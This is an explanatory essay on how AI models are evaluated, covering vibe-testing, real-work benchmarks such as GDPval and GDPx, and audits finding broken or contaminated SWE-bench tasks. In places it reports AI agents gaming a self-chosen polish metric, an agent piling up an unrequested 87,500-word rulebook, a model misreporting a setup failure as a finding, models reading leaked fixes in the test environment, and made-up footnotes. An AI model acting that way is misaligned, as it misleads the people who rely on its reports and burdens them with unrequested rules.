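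Yang modelled the collection on one by Nicholas Carlini, who took nearly 100 tests from past conversations with language models. These private tests suit their owners' work much better than SWE-bench does, but they have some of the same limits. Most of Carlini's tests check an answer by running code. Yang mostly asks models to change existing projects, and those requests are harder to turn into tests than requests for small new programs.

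Choosing tasks because a model failed them also makes comparisons unfair. If every task is one that Claude failed, a rival of equal ability will look better than Claude, because nobody picked the tasks that the rival failed. Claude might pass some of the chosen tasks on a second try, since its answers vary. The collection is therefore better for checking whether a new model can do something the old one couldn't than for ranking two current models.

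### Interviewing a model

Like Burnham, Mollick thinks that benchmarks reflect something real but that few good ones exist outside mathematics, science and coding. People who care about writing, business advice or empathy therefore have little evidence to help them compare models. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick recommends choosing a model the way an employer chooses an employee.

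Individuals can test models informally. Mollick asks image models for an otter on a plane and language models for the control panel of a starship. Willison asks for a pelican riding a bicycle. One of Mollick's writing tests asks for a paragraph about a person who can speak only 47 more words in their life and is holding their newborn child. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the word count wrong. GPT-5 Thinking got it right but wrote in elaborate metaphors, which somewhat weakened the story. After enough of these tests, a user starts to recognise each model's tendencies.

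Mollick acknowledges the weaknesses of this method. A model gives a different answer each time, a better prompt might have produced a better answer, and the verdict is a feeling. Willison's newer test, which has the same weaknesses, is to ask a model for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York, using real map data. Willison (2026) thought GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both did this worse than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. That is useful to someone who wants animations, but a single attempt by each model is very little evidence of which is better at anything else.

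Asking the same question repeatedly helps show whether models differ consistently in their judgments. Mollick had several models rate the prospects of GuacaDrone, a deliberately dubious business that would deliver guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed a lot between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Mollick would have given it a 2 at most. The question has no answer key, but a company that asks a model about hundreds of ideas will make different decisions if that model always rates them three points higher than another would.

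Mollick recommends that organisations test models more formally, by building realistic tasks from their own work, running them several times and having experts assess the results. This kind of interview is a private benchmark, and the remaining disagreement with Epoch AI is mostly about whose tasks it should include.

### What Mollick noticed about Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2 a series of large projects before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It turned a small keyboard into a game console without any published instructions and wrote six games for the console. It also produced a business plan for a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects.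 The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students.

The faults Mollick found were mostly faults of taste. He asked for an engaging website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors. But the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "accurate and joyless". A benchmark that checked the facts would have scored it highly. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but identified none of them on its own.

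新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of Mollick's review, describes a longer project in which he had teams of Fable 5.2 agents build three-dimensional worlds in code. They made 328 in two days, but the quality was uneven and three teams had independently made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents decided that a world counted as polished if it beat its old version on 12 test screenshots in a blind vote by a panel of AI judges. Teams soon learned to improve only those 12 views.

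In effect, the agents had invented a small benchmark for "polish" and then optimized for it. The agent in charge banned the trick and wrote stricter rules. Within 12 days it had a rulebook of 204 sections and 87,500 words that nobody had asked for, and releasing one new world took about a day. Mollick eventually set up a second team of agents as outside consultants, and output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day. 新智元 reports a similar pattern in a research paper the model wrote for him. The model answered each criticism by adding another analysis and cut nothing, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

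No short test would have uncovered this, because the rules became a problem only after days of work. However, Mollick admits that his instruction was vague and that he often couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the agents or with how he managed them. He also didn't describe giving the same projects to a rival model, so his detailed account of Fable 5.2 gives little evidence about whether another model would do better. The findings of such reviews are also hard to convey to other people. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) says that many of an earlier Fable model's most impressive results would interest only a small part of his audience. One was a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word starts with "s".

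### A study of vibe-testing

Users call this kind of informal evaluation *vibe-testing*. They try a model on their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies how people do this and then tries to automate it.

The researchers first surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through posts on sites such as X and Reddit. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. When asked how they judge answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. So vibe-testers care about correctness as much as benchmark builders do, but many want other things too.

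The sample was far from typical. About 47% were AI experts, another 47% had other technical backgrounds, and only 6%, or about three people, were non-technical. Nearly all used AI every day. People who answer a post about testing AI models are also more likely than others to have tested one. The 86% figure includes anyone who has ever come across even one surprising model, so it doesn't measure how often scores are misleading.

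Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They searched for model names together with words like "feels" and "vibes", and kept only reports that described a concrete test and gave a subjective judgement. They used two language models, chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the relevant passages, then checked the passages by hand. The collection can show what vibe-testers do, but not how common each habit is.

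Vibe-testing, as defined from this material, is personal in two ways. Users adapt what they test, for example by choosing the task, the background information and how much to leave unsaid. They also adapt how they judge the answer, for example by caring more about clarity, tone or ease of reading. In one published comparison, the reviewer asked two models to explain an idea to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, and praised an answer as clear and intuitive. Someone else might use the same prompt and prefer the shorter answer.

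### How the automated version works

The researchers' program imitates both parts. A language model first turns a short description of a user into a profile of what that user asks for and values. The beginner in the study is an undergraduate with limited Python who wants clear, well-explained code, while the advanced developer wants efficient solutions with little guidance. Each profile weights qualities from 1 to 5. Clarity, for example, has a weight of 5 for the beginner and 3 for the developer.

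Next, a language model rewrites ordinary benchmark problems as that user might phrase them. The problems were 100 sampled from each of MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of short programming exercises. Neutral rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user, served as a control.

Two competing models then answer each prompt. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise LLM judges compare the answers on each quality from the user's point of view, and the program combines their verdicts using the weights. The judges compare each pair in both orders, in case they favour whichever answer comes first.

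The table gives the share of MBPP+ comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model.

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

For the beginner, personalising the prompts took GPT-5.1 from losing almost every comparison to winning 77% of them. Neutral rewording made almost no difference, so the personalised content must have caused the change. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 often gives a short solution by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. An ordinary benchmark prompt doesn't include the fact that the reader is a beginner, so GPT-5.1 gets no cue to explain more.

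In the first column, every simulated user judges answers to the same unaltered prompts, but GPT-5.1 wins 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. Changing only the criteria reverses the result. Personalised prompts narrow the gap between the users and reduce GPT-5.1's lead with the developer.

In the other pairs, personalising the prompts sometimes changed the winner. For the beginner, it raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o from 0.09 to 0.94, and Gemini 3 Pro's against the small Gemma 3 4B from 0.48 to 0.93. But when two sizes of Qwen3 were compared, the larger model's win rate with the beginner stayed at 0.54.

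No real beginner took part in these comparisons. The researchers wrote the four main profiles themselves and, as a limited check, added two based on real people's public posts. All the tasks were short programming exercises with a single answer, so the study didn't cover long conversations, essays or the days of work in which Mollick found Fable 5.2's faults. A personalised prompt is also longer than the original, with more context and stricter requirements, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

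The judges are the biggest weakness. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges of their own match, and language models have known biases as graders. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was lower. Itzhak and colleagues call the check on personalised prompts inconclusive and say that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. The rise from 0.03 to 0.77 is therefore good evidence that the framing of a test affects which model a language model prefers, but much weaker evidence that it affects which model people prefer. Most of the pairs also matched a strong model with a much smaller or older one, so it is unclear from these results whether a user could reliably distinguish two models as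 close as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

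## The case for tests made of real work and graded by experts

Several research groups now run larger versions of the job interview that Mollick recommends and publish their findings. They think the best way to measure a model is to give it work that people are normally paid to do and have an expert in that work judge the result. An expert can notice faults that no test program checks for, such as a slide deck too ugly to show a client.

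### How GDPval turns jobs into a score

The best-known test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. They then chose 44 occupations by taking the mostly digital ones with the highest total wages in each sector.

They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, whose past employers include Goldman Sachs, BBC News and Massachusetts General Hospital. The professionals wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or photos, and a finished piece of work by a professional. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, and a few take weeks. Each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set went through at least three human reviews.

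OpenAI tests a model by giving it the same request and files. Another expert from the same occupation then compares the model's work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, it ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied, so a model at around 50% is roughly as good as the professionals.

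The graders could sometimes guess whose work they were reading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

In the 2025 results, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat OpenAI's own. It won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. When models lost, experts most often said the work didn't fully follow the request, for example because a section or a promised file was missing. Factual errors appeared in only 2% to 3% of the work.

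OpenAI also asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They most often called its work usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better.

Those models are now old. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. That score is comparable with Claude's 47.6% only if the same kind of expert graded both.

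### Why a win rate need not hit a ceiling

A win rate against human professionals saturates once models win nearly every time. The organisers can then replace the human's work with a strong model's, because graders can compare any two pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore say that their measure has no "upper limit".

Artificial Analysis already publishes ratings of this kind for a version called GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on it, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. The ratings use the Elo system, like Chatbot Arena's, and the gap between two models predicts how often the stronger one wins:

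$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point gap means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. If a later model beats Opus 5 that often, its rating will be about 1961, and the scale has no upper limit.

Comparing models' work with each other solves the ceiling problem only while graders can still see a difference. If two contracts both look flawless to a lawyer, the lawyer's choice between them is close to random. The ratings also no longer measure models against human work, so an employer can't tell from a rating of 1861 whether a model's work is good enough to use.

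### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from freelancing websites, where clients had already paid people to do them. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects include making 3D product animations, transcribing music and formatting research papers (The Washington Post, 2026).

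A model gets the client's brief and input files, and people compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project in which the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, so a nearly acceptable ring gets no credit.

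| Results published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures appear in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and the November figures in Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In January 2026 one of the researchers, Jason Hausenloy, told The Washington Post that models were "not close" to automating real jobs. The top score has risen more than sixteenfold since the launch, from 2.5% (six of 240 projects) to 41.3% (about 99).

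In the autumn of 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave opposite impressions of how well AI could do professional work. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on almost half of GDPval's tasks, but the best agent did so on only one in forty of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. This is probably right, because both benchmarks use the same standard, counting work that is at least as good as a person's. GDPval asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects involve animation, audio or 3D design, which models were much worse at. A claim that a model is as good as a professional is therefore of little use unless it lists the work involved.

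The two tests also measure different things from a programming benchmark. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they also found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, a weakness the tests share with programming benchmarks, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

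### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, has argued that the field is "searching under the streetlight". Ho objects that models caught up with the experts on GDPval soon after its release, but the economic effects were still muted. Benchmarks have to be quick to run repeatedly, which favours clean tasks with a clear end. Ho proposed giving up some rigour and trying models on actual work.

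In February 2026 Ho tried AI tools on three pieces of work from Epoch AI. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can operate web pages, copied a finished article into the newsletter's publishing system but made up the footnotes. Ho normally needs about two hours for that last job and finds it boring. He put the chance that AI could do it unaided by the end of 2026 at about 10%.

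Epoch AI repeated the exercise more systematically in October. The new test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff marked the results by hand against a rubric, using the standards they apply to each other's work.

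Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric's criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes where their work fell short. For one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave those models too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

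Fable 5.1 had trouble with graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one. The leading models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that required picking up a pattern from examples or using their own judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

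Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The remaining test is therefore harder than Epoch AI's work as a whole.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reran the tests in November with six recent models. None reached the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models analysing a data center reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

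GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A buyer who looked only at the index would have no reason to prefer either model for this kind of work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This may explain the gap, because an index of tests with precise instructions and automatic scoring would hide both habits, while colleagues who asked for a usable chart would notice them. Mowshowitz's account is based on using the model and reading other people's reactions, so it doesn't establish why Epoch AI's graders marked Astra down.

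### Why 65% of a rubric is still rejected work

Every piece of work behind the 65% score would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score as a job two-thirds done.

Part of the reason is that criteria differ in importance. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built with bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. In one of its tasks, a musician's widower asks a law firm about the rights to her albums. Two of the 22 criteria in the rubric require the answer to be a legal memorandum and to stay under 1,500 words. Two others require it to conclude that the albums were not "works made for hire" and that the copyright therefore first belonged to the musician. A memorandum could get both conclusions wrong and still meet up to 20 of the 22 criteria, or 91%.

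Easy criteria can also raise a model's average score. In Epoch AI's tests, models could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments someone could carry out. A model that always gets credit for its ideas but rarely for its experiments can get a respectable score even though most of its research plans are unfinished.

Somebody also has to find the mistakes, since the work doesn't arrive with the failed 35% marked. Patwardhan and colleagues put numbers on this for GDPval. Suppose a professional has a model try a task once, reviews the result, and redoes the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. With *H* for the human's time on the task, *M* for the model's, *R* for the review and *w* for the model's win rate, the work speeds up by a factor of

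$$\frac{H}{M+R+(1-w)H}$$

On average, the task took a human 404 minutes and reviewing the model's output took 109. GPT-5 alone took about 4.5 minutes, which was about 90 times as fast as the human. It won 39% of its comparisons, so the professional had to redo the other 61%, adding an average of 246 minutes per task. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, which reduces the speed-up from 90 times to 1.12 times. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% and made the professional slower than working alone. At a win rate of 80%, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.1 times.

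The calculation may underestimate the time saved because it assumes that a professional would discard a flawed draft, when fixing it might be quicker. It also favors the model by leaving out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses. But it explains how a model can do well on a test of real work and still save little time, and why the savings grow quickly once most of the model's work needs no correction.

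### Which occupations should count

Anyone who builds a test of real work has to decide whose work to include. GDPval selects work by its value in today's economy. Agents' Last Exam, which the computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues released in 2026, takes roughly the same approach. Its tasks cover 55 non-physical occupations from the US government's official classification. More than 300 experts from science, law, medicine and other fields helped build it.

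Like GDPval, Agents' Last Exam is built from projects that a human expert has completed, but a program grades the work. In the announcement, quoted in *AI #172*, Song promises "No vibes. No human judges." Anyone can therefore repeat the test and get the same marks for the same work. But the test can include only projects whose results a program can check, so it may favour the parts of each occupation that look most like programming. For example, a radiologist's measurement would be easier to include than the conversation with the patient afterwards.

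Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. There are 122 public tasks, so first and fourth place are only four tasks apart. The models also ran in different harnesses. Gemini 4 Carbon has a second score of 77.4%, which presumably gives credit for partly correct work. If so, this is another case of a model getting most of the work right but passing fewer than half of the tasks.

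In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues against choosing occupations by their share of the economy, because AI affects some kinds of work far more than others and the gap will grow. Many tasks are already too easy to justify paying for the best models. The firm's benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields in which it expects the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and leaves out others such as government and real estate. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised companies to write the 206 tasks.

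GDPx is much harder than the other tests. When it was released in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Epoch AI found the opposite order when it tested models on its own work that month. Both tests use realistic tasks, and neither organisation develops the models it tests, so the choice of work seems enough to change which model wins. A chip designer and an editor at a research institute could therefore reasonably buy different models.

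Leading models have safety filters that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and a blocked task scores zero on GDPx. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes the fields where this happens. They think either ranking is defensible, because a refusal makes the model less useful to a biologist but isn't evidence that it couldn't have done the task.

The case for GDPx is strong for tracking the most advanced models, since a test on which every model scores 80% would soon be useless for that. The case is much weaker for an employer who wants help with invoices. Its 11 fields also reflect the firm's own view of what is valuable, and several, including software engineering, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, rely heavily on writing code. GDPx may therefore repeat some of the bias towards programming that tests of real work were supposed to correct.

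Choosing work by its share of the economy also leaves gaps. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports how much of human work the existing tests for AI agents cover. GDPval had the widest coverage, at 47.8% of work activities, and all the benchmarks together covered only 56.5%. The article suggests that agents for administrative, financial and managerial work could produce more economic value than the current focus on software, which is nearly the reverse of SemiAnalysis's advice. The disagreement is about the purpose of the score, which no experiment can settle.

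### Objections to grading real work

Expert grading is expensive. GDPval needs 1,980 comparisons for one model, which at more than an hour each take about a year of full-time work, and Ho guesses that building the test cost millions of dollars. A company can't repeat this grading for every trial version of a model, as it can with SWE-bench. OpenAI offers an automated grader as a cheaper option but still recommends human experts. An organisation that only wants to choose between two models needs far less work. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of his three tasks.

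But a cheap test has few tasks, so its results can mislead. With 11 tasks, each is worth about 9 percentage points, so Fable 5.2's 17-point lead could come largely from two tasks that happened to suit it. Scores also vary from one attempt to the next, and Epoch AI gave each model only one attempt. When Fennelly and colleagues ran 23 models three times on each of the 200 APEX cases, a model's best and worst scores on the same case differed by 12 points on average. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index is more convincing because it amounts to nearly 50 projects.

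Epoch AI's results also depend on what one small research organisation considers good work. Its staff wrote the tasks, set the standard and did the marking. Another employer might have accepted the crowded chart, or cared more about speed. Hughes and Alexander (2026) provide some outside support for the general pattern in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*. They used a rubric to mark models' work on 40 complete projects and found that most recent models did well on the structured parts, but overall success varied considerably from model to model. Ho says his results reveal little about jobs unlike his, and he suggests that people in many fields test models on their own jobs.

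The most serious objection is that even in realistic tasks, somebody has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the request. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on confidential data or on specialised software. OpenAI measured part of the effect of this preparation by cutting its requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing explanations of where to find figures in the files, how to approach the problem and how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Scores on fully specified tasks are therefore likely to overstate how well a model would handle a two-line request from a busy manager.

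The tests are harder than a job in one respect, because a new employee can ask what a request means and correct the first draft, while the models in Epoch AI's October test could do neither. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly give it only part of a task, so a test of unaided work doesn't measure how well AI performs the way most people use it now. A model that fails alone may be excellent with a supervisor, and models could rank differently in the two situations.

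Companies also report many of these scores about their own products. OpenAI built GDPval and sells models tested on it, although it published results in which a rival won. The Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index scores for July, while the 41.3% comes from Anthropic, which listed competing models alongside its own. The larger worry is that companies choose which comparisons to announce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, compares how quickly the new model and the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That helps an existing customer decide whether to upgrade, but someone choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would need results from the same test on Claude.

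## Whether a benchmark score can be taken at face value

A benchmark score should at least measure what share of the tasks a model can do. In 2026 OpenAI audited the two best-known programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and concluded that neither measures this reliably for leading models.

The February audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or human.

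In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working solutions over details nobody had asked for. In one task, Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, was ignoring the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The original fix included a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load a function by that name. The issue description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes the tests before they check anything.

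In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they covered things the issue didn't describe. For example, one task came from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of those bugs but tests for all three, so models often fixed that bug and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. o3 reliably passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests can't be impossible, but they could be too lenient, and an audit that starts from failures would miss that. METR (2026) looked for lenient tests by paying four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged many of these patches.

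### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from later release notes, which an engineer working on the old code could not have read.

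OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for memorized answers to every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to get a model to reproduce what it had memorized. Other models rated how much each model reproduced and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much of the answer, and OpenAI's staff read the worst cases. All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Given a short piece of one issue, GPT-5.2 produced the human fix with the correct file, function and new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from code that a fix had removed.

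OpenAI's published examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points the models gained as a result. OpenAI did not publish a count of the affected tasks, and a model that can recite a fix may also be able to solve that task without remembering the fix.

### The highest score an honest model can reach

Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% are broken, which is 82 tasks or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. This is the benchmark's *noise ceiling*, the highest score a model can reach honestly when some tasks are broken.

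The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That was fewer than 3 points below the ceiling, but anyone who assumed the scale ended at 100% would have thought that models still had a fifth of the job to learn and that progress was slowing.

Others had put the ceiling higher. The team that created SWE-bench placed it at 87% to 95%, according to a Latent Space article that xskill republished. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%.

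By September 2026 the top score was 97%, above all of these estimates. That model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered broken, unless someone had repaired them. Some of those passes may be legitimate, because a good programmer can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. But the easiest way to pass a test that requires a function name the task never mentions is to remember the answer. A higher score above the ceiling may therefore mean that the model is more contaminated.

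### The replacement had the same problem

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro too in July, after the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

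Many of the flaws were familiar, such as tests that required details missing from the task description. OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. Contributors to a project discuss a change at length and then write tests for the solution they chose, so the issue and the tests were never meant to form a self-contained exam.

Other tests were too lenient and passed incomplete work. An independent audit of 100 random tasks, posted online a day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, had already found this to be the most common problem. One task asked for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another task, a test checked whether the number 3 was absent from a list that didn't contain it and wrongly expected the answer "false", so a correct program would fail.

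The ceiling is higher than 70% because some of the flaws raise scores instead of lowering them. OpenAI's engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and lenient tests don't stop a model from passing. That leaves about 180 tasks that an honest solution could fail, so the ceiling is roughly 75%, or roughly 77% by the agents' figures. The record of 80.3% is above both, so the model that set it must have passed at least 26 of the tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions.

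Some models had found the answers in the test environment. A May 2026 audit by Datacurve, a data company, found that the benchmark's files included each project's full version history, VentureBeat reports. That history contained the human fix, and Claude had sometimes read it. Datacurve also found that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, but OpenAI's audit later found similar faults in the tests.

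Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, describes a corrected version of the benchmark by researchers at three Chinese institutions. When they closed the leaks, the score of one of the highest-ranked models fell by 21.48 points. Claude Fable 5 led GPT 5.5 by 21.7 points in June, so leaks can raise a score by about as much as the gap between two leading models.

Artificial Analysis had stopped using SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's second audit came out. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that it replaced a subset of the benchmark with DeepSWE in June 2026, but gives no reason. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote DeepSWE's problems and tests specially for it, its solutions needed about 5.5 times as much code, and scores ranged from 5% to 70%, so it separated models well. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE as well after about four months. The index has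 gone through eight versions since May, and scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

### How big a gap has to be

Even a benchmark without broken tasks gives an uncertain score, because its tasks are a sample of the many that its builders could have chosen. A model that can do 80% of all such tasks will score a little above or below 80% on any particular 731. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

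$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{731}}\approx 1.5\text{ percentage points}$$

When two models' scores each have a standard error of this size, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points. Statisticians usually call a gap real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by that much in only about one in 20 comparisons. Two models that score around 80% on SWE-Bench Pro must therefore differ by about 4 points, or 30 tasks, for the gap to count as real.

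The same calculation can be applied to some of the leads described earlier, if every task counts as a pass or a fail.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models compared | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.5 | 21.7 points | about 5 |
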